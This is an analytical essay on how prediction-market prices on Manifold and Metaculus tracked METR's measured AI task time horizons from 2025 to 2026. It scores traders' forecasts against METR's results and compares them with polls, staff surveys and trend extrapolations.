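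*s* / *p* = (1 − *s*) / (1 − *p*),

which is true only when *s* equals *p*. At a price of 57%, then, 57% of traders think the chance is higher than 57%. How much higher doesn't affect the price. The other 43% might think the chance is just under 57% or zero, so the average belief could be anywhere between *p*² and 2*p* − *p*², which here means 32% to 82%.

A trade in Manifold's doubling-time market comes close to this. jim offered to bet Ṁ1,000 at 7% that the doubling time would be under 3 months, and Bayesian took most of the offer with Ṁ12,000 of NO. The matching YES shares cost jim about Ṁ900, or 7% of the money in the trade. jim's best guess was 2.86 months, so he presumably thought YES was more likely than not. If he put the chance at 55% and Bayesian put it at 3%, their average was 29%, far above the 7% price.

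Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, reply that few people bet everything on a small disagreement. They consider traders with logarithmic utility, for whom each doubling of wealth is worth the same. A trader with wealth *y* who believes the chance is *q* then buys

*y* × (*q* − *p*) / (*p* × (1 − *p*))

shares, or sells if the result is negative. Purchases and sales balance only when *p* is the average belief, weighted by wealth. If Bayesian had twelve times as much mana as jim, the weighted average of 55% and 3% would be exactly 7%.

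With other attitudes to risk, the gap between the price and the average belief was typically within a percentage point when beliefs spanned 10 points. It grew when people disagreed more and when the price was near 0 or 100%. Wolfers and Zitzewitz also tested whether prices match average beliefs using data from the eve of the 2004 US election, when a contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost 55 cents and polls found that 62% of people thought he was more likely to win. Every model they fitted to those two numbers gave an average belief close to 55%.

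Mid-range prices in the METR markets are therefore probably near the traders' wealth-weighted average belief, while traders could disagree seriously even when the price is 7%. Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) objects that a price is useful if it predicts well, whether or not it matches the average belief. Manski doesn't offer a better way to combine what people know, but he does suggest asking informed people directly and rewarding them for accuracy, which would also reveal how much they disagree. The poll of METR's staff was close to this but offered no reward.

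### What kind of news moved the price

On Manifold, the price of "8 to 16 hours" in the February market rose from 13% around January to 92% after METR measured Claude Opus 4.6. The price also depended on whether a model would be released and measured in time, so not all of the rise was news about capability. Suppose traders had put a 60% chance on a company having a good enough model, 50% on its meeting the release deadline and 80% on METR then reporting in time. The price would have been 24%. An announcement that the model was coming out the next week would have doubled it to 48%, even though traders had learned nothing new about the model's capability.

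Comparing several markets helps to separate these causes.

| News | Horizon market ending soon | Horizon market ending later | FrontierMath market |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model is better than expected | Rises | Rises | Probably rises |
| A release slips by two months | Falls | Little change | Little change |
| METR takes longer to test models | Falls | Little change | No change |
| METR's new tasks give longer horizons | Rises | Rises | No change |

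In markets this thin, the comparison works only for large moves. Changes in METR's method are the hardest to spot afterwards. The median rose by 42% between the two copies of the August market. METR's revision alone had raised GPT-5's horizon by more than that, so someone who saw only the prices couldn't rule out that only the measurement had changed. The release of Opus 4.5 between the two copies is a better explanation for the rise.

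### How people use the prices

Forecasters use prices to check their own numbers. In one online discussion, a reader applied a forecaster's method to OSWorld, a test of how well models operate a computer, and got a score of about 80% by the end of the year. The reader said this looked high, including by comparison with the price on Manifold, and asked whether the forecaster stood by it. He explained his reasoning, working out a doubling time of about four months, and largely stood by the number.

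Commentators cite market prices to put events in proportion. During protests in Iran, Astral Codex Ten quoted a 20% chance that the country's supreme leader would lose power by the end of the month, and found this more helpful than trying to judge the protests from the coverage. It noted that most news articles about the protests didn't mention the market. News outlets do cite markets on elections. On the evening of the 2024 US election, Le writes, they reported a price of 62 cents as a "62% probability of winning". His results suggest that such a price for a political contract may have been too close to 50%.

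Surveys and markets also influence each other. The Manifold user Bayesian reminded traders in the comments under the site's copy of the AI Digest question that the survey was about to close, so some people probably took part in both. Agreement between the two is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts.

Proposals to tie decisions to prices go back at least to Hanson, who recommended prediction markets as tools for companies and governments. The best-known government attempt was a programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency, to explore whether futures markets could predict terrorist attacks and so help prevent them. DARPA cancelled it in the summer of 2003 after public criticism, as Manski recounts. There is no documented case of a company or government tying a decision to a METR market.

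Basing a decision on a market price would give people a reason to manipulate the price, as Page and Clemen warn, and Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment showed how cheaply they could do it on Manifold. The decision could also change the outcome traders are trying to predict. Suppose a government promised to delay new models whenever traders saw more than a 50% chance of a 32-hour horizon by December. A delayed model can't set a record by December, so traders who expected a delay would sell. The price might then stay below 50% because of the government's promise, even if every trader believed that a company already had such a model.

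## How the forecasts have compared with the results

Josh You's February 2026 market is the clearest test of the traders, because its deadline has passed and METR's figures point to one answer. One copy on Manifold, saved in March, shows "6 to 8 hours" at 57% and "8 to 16 hours" at 13%. These prices must date from between 19 December and 4 February, before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February. Traders gave only 0.6% to "2 to 4 hours", so they already knew that METR had put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes on 19 December. They also still gave 25% to "4 to 6 hours", which METR ruled out on 4 February by adding GPT-5.2 at about 6.5 hours.

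Opus 4.6 had the longest time horizon METR reported before the deadline, so "8 to 16 hours" was the correct answer. Traders had put the probability of that range below 17%, the figure for an even split across the six ranges.

The usual way to score such a forecast is to square the gap between each price and the result, counting the winning range as 1 and the others as 0, and add up the squares. A lower score is better. The traders' prices score 1.15 and an even split scores 0.83. But this method penalises a near miss as much as a distant one, and "6 to 8 hours" is next to the winning range. A ranked score accounts for distance by comparing the running total of the prices with that of the results at each boundary between ranges. Traders put 83% on a record under 8 hours, so that boundary adds 0.69 to their score, but they did well at the others. Their ranked score is 0.76, against 0.86 for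 the even split.

Even this makes the forecasts look better than they were, because METR had already ruled out the two lowest ranges. Someone who knew only that and spread their mana evenly over the other four would have scored 0.38.

### Others who underestimated Opus 4.6

Other forecasts for early 2026 were also too low. After Anthropic released Opus 4.6 but before METR published its result, one forecaster asked followers on X to guess the horizons of two new models. Their answers averaged 7.9 hours for Opus 4.6 and 8.7 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. They also had the order wrong, as METR estimated GPT-5.3-Codex's horizon at about 5.8 hours, less than half of Opus 4.6's. The forecaster's own estimate for Opus 4.6 was 8.7 hours, based on other benchmarks and adjusted down because AI companies tend to publish their most flattering scores.

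| Forecast | Hours | METR's 12 hours divided by the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Trend from Opus 4.5, doubling every 7 months | 6.5 | 1.8 |
| February market, median before 4 February | 6.8 | 1.8 |
| Poll on X | 7.9 | 1.5 |
| Trend from Opus 4.5, doubling every 4 months | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| Estimate from other benchmarks | 8.7 | 1.4 |

The traders had the hardest job because they bet before the model came out. Their median almost exactly matched the slower trend line. In a 2025 copy on Manifold, one trader called 6 to 8 hours "the obvious bet to make based on current trends", then mentioned that they had placed a couple of contrarian orders for longer horizons.

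People who studied the models closely were surprised too. An author at Redwood Research writes that Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 significantly exceeded his expectations, and that Opus 4.6 then exceeded his expectations again.

METR's figure may have been too high. In a March post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) says that most reasonable changes to its statistical model would lower recent 50% horizons, and that many would raise the 80% ones. Cutting the estimate for Opus 4.6 by a third would have put it at 8 hours. Traders who bought "6 to 8 hours" could therefore have been nearly right about Opus 4.6 and still have lost, because the market pays out on the number METR reports.

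### The August market, from September to February

The August 2026 market on Manifold has a longer price history. It starts in September 2025, when the market had 13 traders, and continues with copies saved in October, mid-December and early February. The ranked scores below are based on "16 to 24 hours" being the answer, which is the best reading of the rules if Claude Mythos Preview counts as released. An even split scores 0.86.

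| Copy | METR's record at the time | Median forecast | Chance of 16 hours or more | Ranked score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 11.5 hours | 30% | 0.90 |
| October 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 10.1 hours | 22% | 1.14 |
| Mid-December 2025 | 2 h 42 min | 8.9 hours | 15% | 1.41 |
| February 2026 | About 5 hours or more | 12.6 hours | 21% | 0.84 |

The forecast got worse throughout the autumn, while the number of traders doubled from 13 to 26. In METR's results from those months, Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to beat GPT-5, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max raised the record by only 25 minutes. Traders seem to have concluded that progress was slowing. METR published its result for Opus 4.5 a few days after the December copy, and by February the median had recovered.

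So little was traded in this market that small bets could move the probabilities. Between two copies of the Manifold market from December, traders bet just Ṁ65, and the probability of "8 to 12 hours" fell from 27% to 25%. But a few isolated bets can't explain a decline that lasted three months.

Extending a trend line from GPT-5 in September would have given a forecast of 8.1 hours by the end of August 2026 if time horizons doubled every 7 months, or 21 hours if they doubled every 4 months. The traders' median was between these two forecasts in all four copies of the market. METR's estimate of "at least 16 hours" for Mythos Preview fits the faster trend better.

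The same traders can be called too cautious or quite accurate, depending on whether the market counts Mythos Preview as released. If neither it nor GPT-5.6 Sol counts, and the record is still Opus 4.6's 11 hours 59 minutes, the answer is "8 to 12 hours". All four copies then beat an even split, which would score 0.53. The December prices score best, at 0.34, and the September prices worst, at 0.45.

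### Forecasts for the end of 2026

More people have forecast the record at the end of 2026, and they can be compared on the same thresholds.

Nikola polled METR's staff when the record was still GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 2 hours 42 minutes, so the poll took place between 19 November and mid-December 2025. The answers imply a median slightly above 20 hours. The record would have to double almost three times in 13 months to reach that level, and one reader replied, "This would be way above-trend??"

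Traders were less optimistic at the time. Their mid-December median of 8.9 hours for the end of August implies a doubling every 5.5 months, or about 15 hours by the end of the year. METR's staff may have had an advantage, since some of them could have seen early results for Opus 4.5, which came out on 24 November. There's no evidence either way.

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who now works at METR, made a forecast on 14 January and revisited it a month later in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026). Based on the long-run trend, she had expected somewhat less than 20 hours, but she raised her median to 24 because progress might have sped up. Her 20th percentile was about 15 hours and her 80th was about 40. By 1 February, the median in the threshold market on Manifold was 20.4 hours.

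| Forecast for the end of 2026 | Over 16 hours | Over 32 hours | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR staff, late 2025 | 68% | 29% | Just over 20 hours |
| Cotra, 14 January | About 76% | About 33% | 24 hours |
| Threshold market, 1 February | 71% | 23% | 20.4 hours |

Cotra's two percentages are interpolated between her percentiles on a logarithmic scale. If the final figure is above 16 hours, as seems very likely, the squared errors at that threshold will be 0.10 for the staff, 0.06 for Cotra and 0.08 for the traders. These differences are too small to show that anyone forecast better. The errors at the 32-hour threshold would differ more, but they depend on what METR reports from the longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues introduced in November.

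METR's trend lines gave a much wider range of forecasts. Starting from Opus 4.5's time horizon of 320 minutes, METR's doubling times of 196, 131 and 89 days lead to horizons of 22, 45 and 122 hours by the end of 2026. The traders' median was close to the lowest of these, only days after METR had published the faster doubling times.

There was a reasonable argument for cautious forecasts. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) puts the recent pace at one doubling every 3.5 months, or about tenfold a year, but predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. It attributes much of the recent speed to AI companies rapidly increasing the amount of reinforcement learning in training. They can't keep increasing it at the same rate once it takes up a sizable share of their computing budget.

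That slowdown hadn't arrived by April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 16 hours or more, while even METR's fastest trend line reaches about 15 hours by then. But the interval for that estimate is wide enough to include the 11 hours on the middle line.

Cotra gave up on her January forecast as soon as she saw the result for Opus 4.6. METR's suite had 19 software tasks of more than 8 hours, and the model solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. She now guessed that agents would have a horizon of over 100 hours by the end of the year. One of her reasons was that very long projects usually break down into shorter ones, so an agent that can consistently do 80-hour tasks might be able to keep making progress on a project of any size. However, she doubted that METR could build tasks long enough to measure this. She is therefore forecasting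 what agents can do, while the threshold market pays out based on what METR publishes, so she and a trader who bet on 25 hours could both be right.

Others tried to avoid METR's measurement limit by using the Epoch Capabilities Index. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converts Mythos Preview's jump on the index into 2.86 doublings of the time horizon in two months, from Opus 4.6's 12 hours to 87 hours. METR's estimate of "at least 16 hours" is consistent with that. The 55-hour upper limit of METR's interval is only weak evidence against it, since METR considers all measurements in this range unreliable.

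An earlier conversion of this kind was inaccurate. In December 2025, Aigazine reported that Epoch had predicted time horizons of 4.9 hours for Gemini 3 Pro, 3.5 for GPT-5.2 and 2.6 for Opus 4.5. METR's figures were about 3.7, 5.9 and 4.9 hours, so Gemini 3 Pro, which Epoch had ranked first, came last. The index had closely matched METR's earlier results, accounting for 92% of the variation among them (R² = 0.92). But those results covered a huge range of horizons, and it's much easier to tell a weak model from a strong one than to rank three models released within a month.

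Traders' forecasts later rose to match those of the optimists. On 1 February, traders gave a 53% chance of more than 20 hours by the end of the year. In June, they gave nearly the same event a 96% chance on Manifold's list of AI questions.

### The 80% markets did better

Traders were more accurate about the 80% horizon. The price on whether a model would reach 3 hours at 80% reliability during 2026 was 79% in a Manifold copy from 25 March and 86% in one from 19 April. In May, METR estimated Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes. If Metaculus accepts that figure, the squared error is 0.04 for the March price and 0.02 for the April price.

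According to Blockchain News, the result of 3 hours 6 minutes matched the median prediction for the end of the year among superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute. A median of about 3 hours means that they gave roughly even odds of passing the 3-hour threshold, so their squared error would be about 0.25. Comparing them with the traders may be unfair, because they may have answered before the traders saw the models of early 2026. The result also passed the threshold by only six minutes, and the measurement has a very wide error range.

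The traders' largest miss was on the 50% time horizon and their best result was on the 80% horizon, which may not be a coincidence. Readers of *METR Time Horizons* pointed out that Opus 4.6 was well above the trend at 50% but almost exactly on the old line at 80%. One of them suggested that noise had inflated the recent 50% figures, and another replied that some of METR's own staff thought so too. If they are right, traders who extrapolated the trend in January had a sound view of progress and lost because of a flaw in the measurement. Alternatively, models' ability to do long tasks may really be improving faster than their reliability.

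### Whether prices led METR or followed it

If traders know something that METR hasn't published, prices should move towards the result before it comes out. Mostly they moved afterwards.

The clearest case is Manifold's *Ratio of Claude Mythos METR 50% to 80% time horizon*, which had eight traders and ten possible ranges. The creator noted that models from 2024 typically had ratios between 3 and 5. Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% time horizon of 1 hour 10 minutes, a ratio of about 10. On 19 April, traders gave a ratio between 5 and 7.5 a 12% chance, only slightly above the 10% it would have if all ten ranges were equally likely. METR published its results on 8 May, and by the next day traders had raised that range to 97%.

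Traders also followed METR's results when they were misleading. In November 2025, traders on plex's Manifold question gave an 84% chance that the doubling time would exceed 6 months for at least four months before 2026. METR's result for Opus 4.5 came in December, and the price was 18% in a copy from 7 February. Some of the 84% may reflect the wording, because on one reading of the question the slowdown had already happened that summer. But the price was high in the same weeks that traders in the August market were lowering their forecasts, which suggests traders in both markets were reacting to the same run of modest results.

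In the doubling-time market, the price was close to what could be calculated from METR's data. The prices in a March copy on Manifold have a median of 3.9 months, and bh's figure was 3.7 months if no further results came out that year, so traders expected the rest of the year to change the answer very little. They did think an extreme pace was more likely than before. "Under 3 months" had risen to 18%, from the 7% at which jim and Bayesian traded in January.

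The price of "16 hours or more" appears to have risen before METR published its result. It was 4% in the earlier copy, but on about 7 February jim and Bayesian haggled over it at 10% to 15%. That was two days after Anthropic released Opus 4.6 and 13 days before METR published. Traders had evidently raised their expectations after seeing the model, although the result fell in the next range down.

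The other sign is the rise from 79% to 86% in the 3-hour market. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview between the copies showing those two figures, a month before METR added it, so traders could use the company's own results. In both cases traders were quicker than METR because running an evaluation takes weeks, and anyone who read the announcement could have made the same adjustment.

Prices didn't always adjust as soon as METR published a result. On Manifold, "16 hours or more" was still at 25% after the result for Opus 4.6 came out, when Terminator2 called that price too high. It later fell to 7%.

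### Too few results to judge the traders

Many forecasts never get a result. In May 2026, 49 traders had bet a total of Ṁ13,000 on Manifold's *Claude Sonnet 4.6 METR 50% time horizon*, and their median forecast was 8.9 hours. One trader, Terminator2, expected 11 to 14 hours, while another, Max Lennartson, expected less than Opus 4.5's roughly 5 hours. METR's log still had no entry for the model on 2 September, so neither forecast could be checked. Bayesian also opened markets on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which METR hadn't measured either.

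Missing results can bias the record as well as shorten it. METR tends to prioritize models that matter for assessing the risks of autonomous AI, which are usually the strongest ones. If disappointing models go unmeasured more often, traders will look more pessimistic than they were.

The forecasts that have results aren't independent. On 1 February, traders in the threshold market gave probabilities of 98%, 95%, 92%, 86% and 79% to records above 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 hours. METR's figure for Mythos Preview exceeded all five thresholds, which gave the forecasts an excellent average squared error of 0.015. But the market's format counts one correct forecast five times.

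Mistakes can also share a cause. In January traders gave a 17% chance that the record would reach 8 hours by February, and in mid-December they gave a 15% chance that it would reach 16 hours by August. If these events were independent, well-calibrated traders would be wrong about both only 2.5% of the time, so missing both would be fairly strong evidence that the traders were poorly calibrated. But both events came from the same burst of progress in early 2026. Once the record had jumped to 12 hours in February, 16 hours by August was no longer surprising, so the chance of missing both could have been close to 15%.

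Someone who always bet on longer horizons than the other traders, whether from insight or natural optimism, would have done well in most of these markets. But jim, the most consistent optimist, still bet on the wrong range in February.

To check calibration properly, one needs many events at similar prices. Suppose a site's 70% prices really do come true 70% of the time. In a sample of *n* independent questions, the observed share will usually fall within

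2 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / *n*)

of 70%. Getting that margin down to 10 points takes 84 questions, all priced near 70%. METR added 21 entries or so to its log in the whole period from March 2025 to May 2026, and only a few of them set records.

Manifold as a whole has enough questions to measure its calibration. The company answers "Are our predictions accurate?" with "Yes!" in the footer of *If most of the economy becomes automated without us all dying*, and outside research also finds its prices well calibrated overall. This is a reason to take an unfamiliar Manifold price seriously, but it is weak evidence of accuracy on any single subject. If traders underpriced 20 METR questions by 30 points each in a sample of 10,000, the site's average error would change by 0.06 points, too little to notice in the overall calibration.
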